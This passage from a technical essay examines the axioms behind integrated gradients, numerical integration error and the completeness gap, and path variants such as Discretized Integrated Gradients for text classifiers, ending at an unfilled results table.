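To repair the path claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that they call non-decreasing positivity. If F never falls along any monotone path from x' to x, then no feature may get a negative score. The product x_1 × x_2 never falls on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the score of −1 breaks the axiom. With this addition, completeness, linearity and dummy again leave exactly the ensembles of monotone paths, now for every network with continuous partial derivatives. (Implementation invariance holds automatically,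 because Lundstrom and colleagues define scores as depending on the function alone.)

An axiom about non-decreasing functions can also determine the scores for all the others. The proof uses the fact that the network has bounded slopes between the baseline and the input, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. For F = x_1 × x_2 − 3x_1 on the unit square, adding 3x_1 is enough. Friedman's theorem then applies to both the sum and the linear function, and by linearity, subtracting the linear function's scores from those of the sum gives the scores for F.

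Another theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU or max units, provided that the scores exist and almost every path in the ensemble meets the kinks only at a negligible set of moments.

The axiom is about embedding coordinates, though it sounds reasonable when stated in words: if restoring a word can only raise the probability of a label, no word should count against that label. A language model is unlikely to be non-decreasing in thousands of coordinates at once, so the axiom's practical effect comes through the proof, which rules out every path that doubles back, whatever the model. A user who accepts the axiom for simple functions must therefore accept the same restriction on paths for complicated ones.

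Without the axiom, it is unclear which methods remain. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that the original four axioms leave exactly the ensembles of arbitrary paths, monotone or not, in which no path exceeds some fixed length. Without a length limit, an ensemble's average may be undefined. Suppose an ensemble gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to paths that circle the unit square 2, 4, 8 and more times before taking the diagonal, with the direction reversing from one path to the next. For x_1 × x_2, each lap moves one unit of credit between the two inputs. After weighting, each path's laps move exactly one unit, in alternating directions, so the average does not converge.

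Lundstrom and colleagues left the conjecture open, so they did not rule out that some method unrelated to paths also satisfies the four axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) builds instead on the version with non-decreasing positivity.

Papers that propose new paths often reuse the 2017 axioms, sometimes in altered form. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) says that all path methods satisfy sensitivity, which it describes as giving a non-zero score to any feature that the model depends on. Integrated gradients does not meet that description. For min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3), it gives x_2 a score of 0, although the function depends on x_2. The original axiom requires a non-zero score only when a single feature differs from its baseline value and the output changes.

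*IG2* (2024) mentions the claim that path methods are unique, then checks four axioms for its own path, which follows the model's gradients. Linearity is not among the four. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adds assumed causal links between features, inherits most of the path family's axioms but fails one. It still satisfies linearity because its extra terms depend only on the causal links, not on F.

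### What symmetry leaves open

The straight-line claim has a proof by contradiction, which is easy to follow using the areas from the previous section. Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1 along a monotone path but don't stay equal. Then on some stretch one of them, say x_1, is ahead of the other, x_2. Let a and b be their common values at the start and end of that stretch. Let c(z) be 0 for z below a, z − a for z between a and b, and b − a for z above b, and let F = c(x_1) × c(x_2).

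This F is symmetric, so the two features should get equal scores. But F changes only on that stretch, where it is a product, so x_1's score is the area under the path inside the square from (a, a) to (b, b). Because x_1 is ahead, the path runs below the square's diagonal, and x_1 gets less than half of the total. On the curve (t, t²), for instance, the stretch is the whole path, F is x_1 × x_2, and the scores are 1/3 for x_1 and 2/3 for x_2.

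Lerma and Lucas noticed that the function in the original proof had two conflicting values in part of its domain, and they rebuilt the proof around a product of this kind. More seriously, they found that the argument covers only features that share both a starting value and an ending value. The original proof considers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. If two features differ in either value, the symmetry axiom does not apply to them, and the path need not be straight.

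Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a formula for such a path:

g_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i − x_i') × t^((x_i − x_i')²)

Each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without turning back, at a pace that depends on how far it has to go. Features with the same endpoints move together, so the method preserves symmetry. Now take F = x_1 × x_2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2). The exponents are 1 and 1/4, so the path is (t, t^(1/4)/2), and the scores are

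A_1 = ∫₀¹ t^(1/4)/2 dt = 0.4

A_2 = ∫₀¹ t × t^(−3/4)/8 dt = 0.1

Integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each feature. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, the value of the product at the input. The second feature's speed is infinite at t = 0, but the scores don't depend on speed, so the same path can be written as (s⁴, s/2), which is smooth.

Lerma and Lucas instead add a quadratic term to the straight line. They describe the resulting path as monotone, but from (0, 0) to (1, 0.1) the second feature drops below 0 before rising to 0.1. The formula with exponents gives a monotone path and supports the same conclusion.

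A stronger symmetry axiom doesn't single out the straight line either. It compares mirrored problems. If F is symmetric, the first feature's score from (1, 0) to (2, 1) must equal the second feature's score from (0, 1) to (1, 2). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn satisfy the axiom with a method that follows the straight line in every problem except those two, where it follows mirror-image staircases.

Affine scale invariance, the axiom about units that Xu and colleagues used, does exclude these examples. It requires the scores to stay the same when someone changes a feature's unit or zero point and adjusts the model to match, as in switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. In the example above, suppose someone records x_2 in a unit half as large. Its value u at the input is then 1 instead of 1/2, and the model is x_1 × u/2. With the input at (1, 1), both exponents are 1, so the path is straight and the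 scores are 0.25 each instead of 0.4 and 0.1, which violates the axiom.

The axiom also extends the symmetry argument to all inputs. Rescaling can turn any baseline and input that differ in every feature into all zeros and all ones, so the path for every baseline and input must be a stretched copy of a single path. Symmetry forces all the features to move together on that path.

### Four sets of axioms that do suffice

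Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of the following sets leaves only integrated gradients.

| Distinctive axioms | Other axioms in the set | Methods and models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | None | Methods that use one monotone path |
| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | All methods with a baseline |
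| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, dummy, completeness | All methods with a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) models |
| The monomial rule and Taylor continuity | None | All methods with a baseline, for analytic models |

The result in the third row extends to ReLU networks if one adds non-decreasing positivity or uses a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not need derivatives. For the result in the fourth row, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation. As the approximation improves, the scores approach those of integrated gradients on the original network, provided that the straight line meets the kinks only at a negligible set of points.

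Cost-sharing theory supplied most of these axioms, and an axiom that suits demands or investments may not suit the coordinates of an embedding.

#### A single path and its units

The restriction to one path matters because averaging over all the staircases also satisfies symmetry, affine scale invariance, linearity, dummy, completeness and non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging admits other methods. Their main objection is the amount of computation, since n features have n! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten words. But if a user has enough compute to average over a sample of the orders, these axioms give no reason to prefer a single path.

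Affine scale invariance deals with changes of unit, which nobody makes to embedding coordinates. But someone could rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the model's first layer. The model would still give the same output for every text, so the explanation should not change either. Affine scale invariance doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only changes to one coordinate at a time.

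Integrated gradients passes this harder test once the coordinate scores are summed for each token, because a rotation keeps a straight line straight and preserves the sum of slope times change. A path required only to be monotone in each coordinate may stop being monotone after a rotation. The test doesn't single out moving all the tokens at once, because moving them one after another, each along its own straight line, also passes.

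#### Proportionality

If F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, this axiom requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value. For example, if a return depends only on the total invested, someone who put in three times as much as a partner should get three times the payout.

The axiom excludes the averaged staircases. For F = (x_1 + x_2)³ at (1, 3), the total is 64, and integrated gradients divides it into 16 and 48. One staircase gives 1 and 63, and the other gives 37 and 27. Their averages are 19 and 45, which are not in the ratio 1 to 3.

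Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It has little appeal for text, because the coordinates of an embedding are not amounts of the same good. A language model whose output depended only on their sum would lose most of what distinguishes one word from another.

#### Symmetric monotonicity

This comparison uses scores per unit of change, A_i/(x_i − x_i'). If F is nowhere steeper in feature i than G is in feature j, then feature i's score per unit in F must not exceed feature j's score per unit in G. A feature that doesn't change must score 0.

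For example, let F = x_1 × x_2 and G = x_2²/2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slope of F in x_1 and the slope of G in x_2 are both x_2, so the axiom requires x_1's score in F to equal x_2's score in G. G doesn't depend on x_1, so dummy gives x_1 a score of 0 in G, and completeness then gives x_2 the whole change in G, which is 1/2. Therefore x_1's score in F must also be 1/2, the same as on the straight line.

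A user might well agree that a coordinate should get more credit per unit if the model always responds to it more strongly, but the example requires more than that. In G, the feature that gets the credit also changes the slope, while in F the slope for x_1 depends on a different feature. Treating the two cases alike assumes that x_1 and x_2 change together, which is the point in dispute when words could change one after another.

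#### The monomial rule

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x_1² × x_2. With a zero baseline, the rule gives each feature a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so x_1 gets 2/3 and x_2 gets 1/3. Taylor continuity extends the rule to other functions by requiring that if the Taylor polynomials of F around the baseline approach F, their scores also approach the scores for F.

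Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the rule with the example x_1^100 × x_2. Averaging over staircase paths gives each feature half the credit, which they call naive, while integrated gradients gives x_1 100/101 of it. The case for an equal split is that setting either feature to 0 makes the product 0. For a language model, neither answer has an obvious meaning, because nobody interprets an embedding coordinate by its exponent in a Taylor series. The rule also directly states what integrated gradients gives for monomials, so it can persuade only someone who already accepts those results.

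### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

Sarpong and Commey still list the 2017 result in their survey and say that having several characterisations strengthens the case for integrated gradients. They add that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That caveat applies only to the first of the four sets of axioms. The other three do not assume a path, but they contain axioms that a user can reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a similar view of their own results. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and they expect other settings to call for axioms that exclude integrated gradients.

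The remaining argument for the straight line is that it is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues call it the simplest path one can define mathematically. Lerma and Lucas show that it is not unique, but they would not abandon it without justification, and they admit that their own counterexample is artificial. The straight line is a sensible default because someone who proposes a curved path has more choices to explain, and could use each one to adjust the scores until they look right.

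However, simplicity depends on the coordinates, since a path that is straight in terms of area is curved in terms of side length. Any good reason for a different path also outweighs simplicity. For text, one possible reason is that the gradient may be more reliable near real words. The axioms cannot confirm or refute this, because they treat F as a function on a space of numbers and do not involve the model's training data.

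## Replacing the integral with a finite sum

The axioms describe exact integrals, but the integral of a deep network's gradient almost never has a closed formula, so software evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points on the path, called nodes, and adds up the results. With too few nodes, the scores differ from the exact scores for the path the user chose, and can even equal the exact scores for a different path.

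### The path sum

Let p_0, p_1, …, p_m be nodes along a path, with p_0 = x' and p_m = x, and write [p]_i for the value of feature i at node p. The path sum for feature i is

A_i ≈ Σ ∂F/∂x_i (p_k) × ([p_(k+1)]_i − [p_k]_i), for k = 0 to m − 1

Each term in the sum multiplies the gradient at node k by the step to node k + 1. Sanyal and Ren use this form for text because it needs a list of nodes but no formula for the path. On a straight line with equal spacing, every step in feature i equals (x_i − x_i')/m, so the sum becomes the feature's change times its average gradient.

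One forward and one backward run of the model give the slopes of all features at a node. The number of runs therefore grows with the number of nodes, however many coordinates the embeddings have.

### Where to evaluate the gradient

The formula above uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step. This is the left rule, and other rules use different points. The table lists five common rules with their standard error orders. In the last column, "integrand" means the slope times the feature's rate of movement, as a function of position t on the path.

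| Rule | Where it evaluates the gradient | Error | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Start of each of m steps | Proportional to 1/m | The integrand is Lipschitz |
| Right | End of each of m steps | Proportional to 1/m | The integrand is Lipschitz |
| Midpoint | Halfway through each of m steps | Proportional to 1/m² | The integrand has a bounded second derivative |
| Trapezoid | Both ends of each of m steps, averaged | Proportional to 1/m² | The integrand has a bounded second derivative |
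| Gauss-Legendre | m unequally spaced nodes with unequal weights | Zero for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1, and shrinks exponentially with m for analytic integrands | The integrand is analytic |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the left rule and quarters that of the midpoint rule. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, offers all five rules, and so does Alibi. Both have used Gauss-Legendre with 50 nodes as their default.

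*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the midpoint rule, with 30 nodes by default, to divide a statistic about a social network among its users. The paper assumes that the output is twice differentiable and quotes the 1/m² rate. Strictly, that rate requires a little more smoothness, because the rule integrates the gradient, not the output. On four statistics whose integrals have exact formulas, sums with 300 steps matched the formulas to within an average of 10⁻⁷ per user.

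An explicit bound for the right rule comes from Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, a study that attributes predictions of Parkinson's disease to genetic variants. On a straight segment of length d, the error in the total of the scores is at most

L × d² / (2m)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which limits how fast the gradient can change. For F = x_1 × x_2 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), L is 1 and d² is 2, so the bound is 1/m. The right rule gives each feature 1/2 + 1/(2m), so the total is too high by exactly 1/m, and the bound cannot be improved. For a real network nobody knows L, so the bound shows how fast the error falls but not how large it is. It also depends only on how smooth the model is along the segment, and not on whether the segment lies near real data.

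A ReLU network meets none of these assumptions, because its slope jumps at every kink. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 3, the slope is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 afterwards. The exact score is 1. The midpoint rule gives 0.75 with 4 nodes, 1.125 with 8, 0.9375 with 16 and 1.03125 with 32. The error halves each time the number of nodes doubles, which is no better than the left rule's rate. BERT and its close relatives use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so the faster rates apply to them, but only once the nodes are close enough together to follow the function's bends.

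### Four steps along a curve

The curve (t, t²) and the function x_1 × x_2 show how the rules differ in practice. The exact scores are 1/3 and 2/3. With four equal steps in t, the nodes are (0, 0), (1/4, 1/16), (1/2, 1/4), (3/4, 9/16) and (1, 1). The slope in x_1 is x_2 and every step in x_1 is 1/4, so the left rule gives

A_1 = 1/4 × (0 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 9/16) = 0.219

The slope in x_2 is x_1, and the steps in x_2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16:

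A_2 = 0 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 3/16 + 1/2 × 5/16 + 3/4 × 7/16 = 0.531

| Rule, four steps | A_1 | A_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.219 | 0.531 | 0.750 |
| Right | 0.469 | 0.781 | 1.250 |
| Midpoint | 0.328 | 0.656 | 0.984 |
| Trapezoid | 0.344 | 0.656 | 1.000 |
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

Both slopes rise along the curve, so the left rule underestimates both scores and the right rule overestimates them. The trapezoid rule averages the two estimates, and its scores add up to exactly 1, though each score is wrong.

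The total is exact because the trapezoid rule gives the exact scores for a different path, the polygon that joins the five nodes. Along each straight segment of the polygon, each slope of x_1 × x_2 changes at a constant rate, so its average over the segment equals the average of its values at the two ends. The polygon runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its scores satisfy completeness. But it lies slightly above the curve, and the area between them, 1/96 or about 0.010, is the amount of credit that moves from x_2 to x_1.

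Gauss-Legendre needs only two nodes to compute both scores exactly here, because the integrands are t² and 2t². However, it requires the path's position and direction at the nodes the rule specifies. When a path exists only as a list of nodes, applying the rule to each straight segment between them again gives scores for the polygon.

### What the completeness gap can detect

The completeness gap, which some papers call Delta, is the sum of the computed scores minus F(x) − F(x'). In the example it is −0.25 for the left rule, 0.25 for the right rule, −0.016 for the midpoint rule and 0 for the trapezoid rule. Choosing the rule with the smallest gap would select the trapezoid rule, even though the midpoint rule gives a more accurate A_1 and the same A_2.

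Even on a straight path, the scores can also be wrong when the gap is zero. Let F = x_1² + 2x_2 − x_2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The features do not interact, so the exact integral along any path gives each of them a score of 1. At the point (t, t) on the straight path, the slopes are 2t and 2 − 2t, which add up to 2. With a single step, the left rule gives scores of 0 and 2, and the right rule gives 2 and 0. Both totals equal 2, the true change in the output. The gap is zero with any number of steps because the errors in the two scores cancel.

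A zero gap therefore does not show that the individual scores are accurate. Doubling the number of nodes and comparing the individual scores is a more informative check. In this example, the left rule's score for x_1 goes from 0 with one step to 0.5 with two and 0.75 with four, so the scores are still changing even though their total is constant.

A gap well away from zero shows that something is wrong, and adding nodes helps to find the cause. Niwarthana and colleagues measured the normalised gap with 10 and 50 steps. It fell from 0.052 to 0.011 for the straight line and from 0.041 to 0.008 for their own path, close to the fivefold drop expected if the error is proportional to 1/m. An estimator that gives each variant a separate path, with all the others held at their final values, had a gap of 0.39 with 10 steps and 0.38 with 50. Adding nodes could not close this gap because the separate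 paths do not join into one, and their totals count interactions between variants more than once or not at all. Enguehard's method of changing one word at a time has a persistent gap for the same reason.

Sanyal and Ren follow Sundararajan and colleagues in accepting an average gap of up to 5 per cent. Whether a smaller gap is worth the computation depends on what the scores are for. Enguehard tested this by applying integrated gradients to the language model BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

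| Steps | Completeness gap | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.304 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| 250 | 0.055 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |

Using five times the computation cut the gap by more than four fifths but barely changed the masking metrics, and sufficiency became slightly worse. The metrics depend only on which words are in the top 20 per cent, about five in an average sentence of 25 words, so a numerical error affects them only if it moves a word into or out of that group. On this model and dataset, 50 steps were enough for highlighting the most important words, but there is more reason to use the extra steps when reporting the scores as amounts.

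### Paths that double back

The path sum approximates a Riemann-Stieltjes integral, which adds up the values of one function (here, the slope) multiplied by the changes in another (the feature's position). The parameter t has to move forward from node to node, but the feature can move backward, which makes its step negative. Sanyal and Ren call monotone paths essential on the grounds that a Riemann sum needs them, but Enguehard disagrees.

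Enguehard is right about the calculation. The sum converges if the slope is continuous along the path and each feature's total movement, up and down, is finite. Every smooth path used for attribution meets the condition on movement, even if it has corners. For example, the left rule with one step per side gives the exact scores of 0 and 1 for x_1 × x_2 on the earlier path from (0, 1) to (1, 1) around three sides of the unit square.

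Enguehard also writes that sensitivity holds on non-monotone paths, citing Lundstrom and colleagues. It does hold for features the model ignores, which still score 0, but it fails for x_1 in this example, which gets no credit even though it is the only feature to change.

So monotonicity restricts which explanations are allowed, but numerical integration does not require it. Niwarthana and colleagues use a weaker restriction. A variant that is the same in the baseline and the input must stay fixed along the path, while the others can reverse direction. This is enough to give every unchanged variant a score of 0.

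### More nodes or a different path

Refining a path adds nodes without changing its course, so the sum gets closer to the same integral. Moving the nodes to another path changes the integral. These two changes are easy to confuse when a path is defined only by a list of nodes, because a longer list may refine the same path or describe a different one.

Doubling the four steps along (t, t²) to eight gives different scores depending on where the new nodes go. If they lie on the curve, the left rule gives 0.273 and 0.602. If each new node is the average of its two neighbours, it lies on the polygon, and the left rule gives 0.281 and 0.594. Both totals are 0.875, so the two sums have the same gap, and this remains true after every further doubling. But the scores on the curve approach 0.333 and 0.667, while those on the polygon approach 0.344 and 0.656. Comparing the scores before and after doubling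 shows whether a sum has converged, but the user still has to know which path the new nodes follow.

Sanyal and Ren insert averages in this way, and three rounds cut their method's average gap from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. Running their search with more nodes, by contrast, produces a different path.

The speed of travel along the path does not affect the exact integral, but it does affect a finite sum, because it determines where nodes equally spaced in time fall on the path. Niwarthana and colleagues apply this to a method for health records that moves along a straight line on an altered schedule. Any change in the scores due to the schedule comes entirely from numerical error.

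Good spacing can still save a lot of computation. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) first measure the output at equally spaced points, then put most of the nodes where it changes fastest. For one image, 31 of 50 nodes fell in the first fifth of the line, where the model's logit rose from 0 to 7.2. Each gradient then has to be multiplied by the distance its node represents, as it is in their formula. A plain average of the 50 gradients would give the first fifth of the line 62 per cent of the weight instead of 20 per cent, and would no longer approximate integrated gradients. Walker and colleagues report that adaptive spacing helps their own method a lot but makes only a minor difference to integrated gradients.

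### Reweighting the gradients

Some methods give parts of the path more weight on purpose. They keep the straight line but multiply the gradient at each point by a weight w(α):

A_i = (x_i − x_i') × ∫₀¹ w(α) × ∂F/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The scores now add up to the integral of w(α) × dF/dα, which generally differs from F(x) − F(x') unless the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. Using more steps cannot remove this difference, because the sum still approximates the weighted integral.

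#### Averaging over baselines on the line

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages integrated gradients over baselines picked at random on the line between x' and x, to reduce the dependence on a single baseline. The path from a baseline at s covers only the part of the line from s to 1. The gradient at α therefore counts only for baselines before α, so its weight w(α) is the probability of drawing such a baseline. If all points on the line are equally likely, w(α) = α.

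This result removes the need for random sampling. The error of an average over m random samples is proportional to 1/√m, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many samples. For smooth models, a weighted Riemann sum with m nodes has an error proportional to 1/m, so one more digit takes 10 times as many nodes.

The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines. For x_1² + 2x_2 − x_2² on the diagonal, with w(α) = α, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1. Every path gives this function scores of 1 and 1, so the unequal split comes from the weighting. It favours x_1 because x_1 has its largest effect near the input, while x_2 has its largest near the baseline.

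Kamalov and colleagues also argue that the method filters noise. If random, independent errors disturb the gradient along the line, the variance of each score falls to a third of its value under integrated gradients, and their simulations with three simple functions are consistent with this. But the weighting also shrinks the scores. For a linear function, it halves each score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise is about 15 per cent larger relative to the score. The lower variance is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is more reliable.

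#### Weighting by the change in output

Walker and colleagues use the weight dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the line. It reduces the influence of gradients from the part of the line where the output is saturated, because those gradients make the attribution look noisy. They also propose as an axiom that a point where dF/dα is zero should contribute nothing.

They state that the method keeps the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, when the path is monotone and the output never falls. The formula does not bear this out. At each point, the unweighted contributions add up to dF/dα, so the weighted ones add up to its square:

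A_1 + … + A_n = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα)² dα

In their introductory example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, dF/dα is 2 over the first half of the line, so the score is 2 although the output rises by only 1. Linearity fails too, since doubling F doubles both the gradient and the weight, which multiplies every score by four. A user can divide the scores by their total to make them add up correctly, but this doesn't change each input's share of the total, which still depends on the weighting.

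The proposed axiom has another drawback. The output can be constant along a line because two features cancel, as in x_1 − x_2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives these features scores of 1 and −1, while the weighted method gives both 0. Praise and criticism in the same review could cancel this way. The weighted method can also reverse a score's sign. For F = −x from 0 to 1, the slope and the weight are both −1, so a feature that lowers the output gets a score of +1.

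Walker and colleagues report that their method outperforms integrated gradients and three of its variants on three image classifiers. They restore or delete pixels in order of score and measure how the output changes. These tests can support the ranking of the pixels, but they don't depend on whether the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

### A total that is exact by construction

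Important Direction Gradient Integration, which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) introduced, makes the completeness gap zero with any number of nodes. For each step it computes the actual change in the output, d = F(p_(k+1)) − F(p_k), and divides d among the features in proportion to their squared slopes at p_k:

Contribution to A_i = d × (∂F/∂x_i)² / [(∂F/∂x_1)² + … + (∂F/∂x_n)²]

The fractions add up to 1, so each step contributes exactly d, and the changes over all steps add up to F(x) − F(x'). This holds even with a single step from baseline to input. The formula fails only if the gradient at a node is zero, because it then divides by zero.

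Yang and colleagues justify the formula by splitting each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Moving at right angles leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation, so they regard that part as noise and discard it. But it can affect the individual scores even when it adds nothing to the total. Take the linear model F = x_1 + 2x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1):

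| Part of the step | Movement | A_1 | A_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| At right angles to it | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Whole step | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Coefficient times value gives 2 for each feature, and so does every path method. Important Direction Gradient Integration gives 0.8 and 3.2 because it leaves out the second row, which records how far each feature moved. If the input is (2, 0) instead, x_2 does not change, yet it gets 1.6 of the total of 2. Its scores also depend on units. Recording x_2 in units half as large, as u = 2x_2, turns the model into x_1 + u, and the first example's scores become 2 and 2.

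Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method violates linearity, but consider this unimportant because people usually explain complex networks rather than linear combinations of models. The linear example is still a fair test because it is the only case where few would dispute the right answer.

When the total is always exact, the gap can no longer be used to detect that there are too few steps. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the original experiments and showed that the method's step rests on a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only when the output changes little between nodes. They predicted that the method would be more sensitive to the number of steps than the method it modifies, and found that it was. They used the insertion score, which measures how quickly the model's confidence returns as the top-ranked pixels are restored. On the image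 classifier InceptionV3, going from 32 to 128 steps raised this score from 0.129 to 0.135 for integrated gradients and from 0.382 to 0.419 with the modification, even though the modified method's gap is zero at both step counts.

In the same figures, the modified rankings did much better on this test. Singhi and Kumari found improvements for most of the ten image classifiers they tried, but when the path gradually sharpened a blurred image, the modification lowered the insertion score on three of them, for example from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2. The insertion score depends only on the order of the pixels, so the improvements do not show that squared slopes divide the output correctly.

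## Paths that stay close to real words

Reweighting gradients changes how much each node counts but not where the nodes are. For text, the main complaint about the straight line is that its nodes don't match any word. Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Sanyal and Ren introduced in 2021, keeps the ordinary path sum but moves the nodes closer to the embeddings of real words.

### Why closeness to words might matter

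The argument for moving the nodes closer to real words is that training directly corrects a model's output only at the embeddings of real words, not at points between them. Gradients far from any word may therefore provide little information about how the model handles text.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute for the models that Sanyal and Ren used. The second half is a conjecture about gradients, which they test only indirectly, by comparing the rankings that different paths produce. A network is a continuous function, so it behaves much the same at points very near a word as at the word itself, but the argument includes no threshold for how near a point must be. The earlier experiments with blended embeddings suggest that models can handle some points well away from any word.

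Nodes can also be close to real words without forming a meaningful sentence together. Suppose that "good" moves close to "fine" while "movie" moves close to "Tuesday". The model receives both nodes at once, as part of a sentence nobody would write. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that their method does little to keep the sentences meaningful. They considered learning a path through a space of realistic texts, as other researchers had done for RNA, but left this for later because such a space is hard to model.

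### How the algorithm builds a path

Each word gets its own path between its embedding w and the padding embedding w'. The search starts at the word and works back towards the padding token, and the path sum then uses the nodes in the opposite order. Before the search, the software lists the K nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary. It then adds one node at a time:

1. Choose an anchor, which is a real word from the current word's list of neighbours.
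2. Keep every coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current value and the baseline value.
3. Replace every other coordinate with the current value, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline, where m is the number of nodes.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with w = (1, 0.8), w' = (0, 0) and m = 4, and the anchor is (0.6, 0.9). The first coordinate, 0.6, lies between 0 and 1, so it stays. The second, 0.9, lies above 0.8, so the algorithm replaces it with

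0.8 − 1/4 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.6

The new node is (0.6, 0.6), at a distance of 0.3 from the anchor. The point on the straight line with the same first coordinate is (0.6, 0.48), which is 0.42 from the anchor.

Lowering the second coordinate from 0.9 to 0.8 would have been enough to satisfy the monotone condition. The resulting point, (0.6, 0.8), is only 0.1 from the anchor, but the path would have made no progress towards the baseline in that coordinate. The rule ensures progress by placing the point farther from the anchor. This extra distance can be larger when an anchor lies beyond the baseline. For example, an anchor of (0.6, −0.2) also becomes (0.6, 0.6), although (0.6, 0) would be much closer to it.

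Sanyal and Ren propose two ways to choose the anchor. GREEDY adjusts every neighbour as above and picks the one that moves the least. MAXCOUNT picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range. The two can pick different neighbours. Suppose one neighbour has a single coordinate out of range, which must move by 0.9, and another has two out of range, which must each move by 0.1. MAXCOUNT picks the first and GREEDY picks the second.

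#### Which point starts the next step

After the first node, the algorithm must set a new current value w, and the whole path is monotone only if w is the adjusted point. Sanyal and Ren write that the anchor becomes the new w, which, taken literally, breaks the condition they set. In the example, the second coordinate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, but a range measured from the anchor extends up to 0.9. If the next anchor is (0.5, 0.85), both of its coordinates count as in range, so the second coordinate rises from 0.6 to 0.85, above its starting value. The correction in step 3 doesn't prevent this. An anchor of (0.5, 0.95) would give a second coordinate of 0.9 − 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.675, still above 0.6.

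The printed algorithms don't follow that sentence. Neither updates w inside its loop, so a program that copied them exactly would return the same node m times. But Sanyal and Ren also describe each step as using "the previous anchor and perturbed points", and using both gives a procedure that works. The search for neighbours continues from the anchor, because only real words have lists of neighbours, while the adjusted point sets the allowed range. With (0.6, 0.6) as the current value, the anchor (0.5, 0.85) becomes (0.5, 0.45), and both coordinates keep falling. This reading also fits a later implementation in the Python library time_interpret, whose *Attribution Models* describes the function that builds the nodes as creating "a monotonic path" to the baseline.

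A program that measured the range from the anchor would still produce a usable path sum, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the sum would lose the guarantees that depend on monotone paths, such as the guarantee that scores won't have the wrong sign.

### Measuring the distance to real words

Sanyal and Ren measure closeness with the word-approximation error. For one word, it is the average distance from the path's nodes to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary:

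Error for word w = (1/m) × Σ (distance from node k to the nearest real embedding), for k = 1 to m

The error for a sentence is the average of its words' errors. If every node were a real word, the error would be 0, but such a path would rarely be monotone.

The error gives every node the same weight, however long the step that follows it, so it depends on how the nodes are spaced along the path. Spacing has no effect on the exact attributions. Suppose the only words near a line lie at 0 and 10. Nodes at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 are 2.5, 5 and 2.5 from the nearest word, an average of about 3.3. Nodes at 8, 9 and 9.5 are 2, 1 and 0.5 from the nearest word, an average of about 1.2. Both sets lie on the same path, so the exact attributions are identical, but the second set has about a third of the error.

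Discretized Integrated Gradients can space its nodes very unevenly. If the padding token is among the neighbours, all its coordinates are in range and it needs no adjustment, so it is the best possible choice under both searches. Once the path reaches the padding token, the rules place every remaining node there too, at zero distance from a real embedding. A lower error can therefore mean that the path runs closer to words, that the nodes are concentrated near its ends, or both.

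### Results on film reviews

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, a smaller version of it called DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a variant trained differently. All three are encoder models, which read a whole text at once. For each model, they used separate versions tuned on three datasets, SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used all 1,821 test sentences from SST2 and a sample of 2,000 reviews from each of the other two, and computed the masking metrics for the top 20 per cent of words. In each pair below, the straight line comes first and GREEDY second.

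| Dataset and model | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Word-approximation error |
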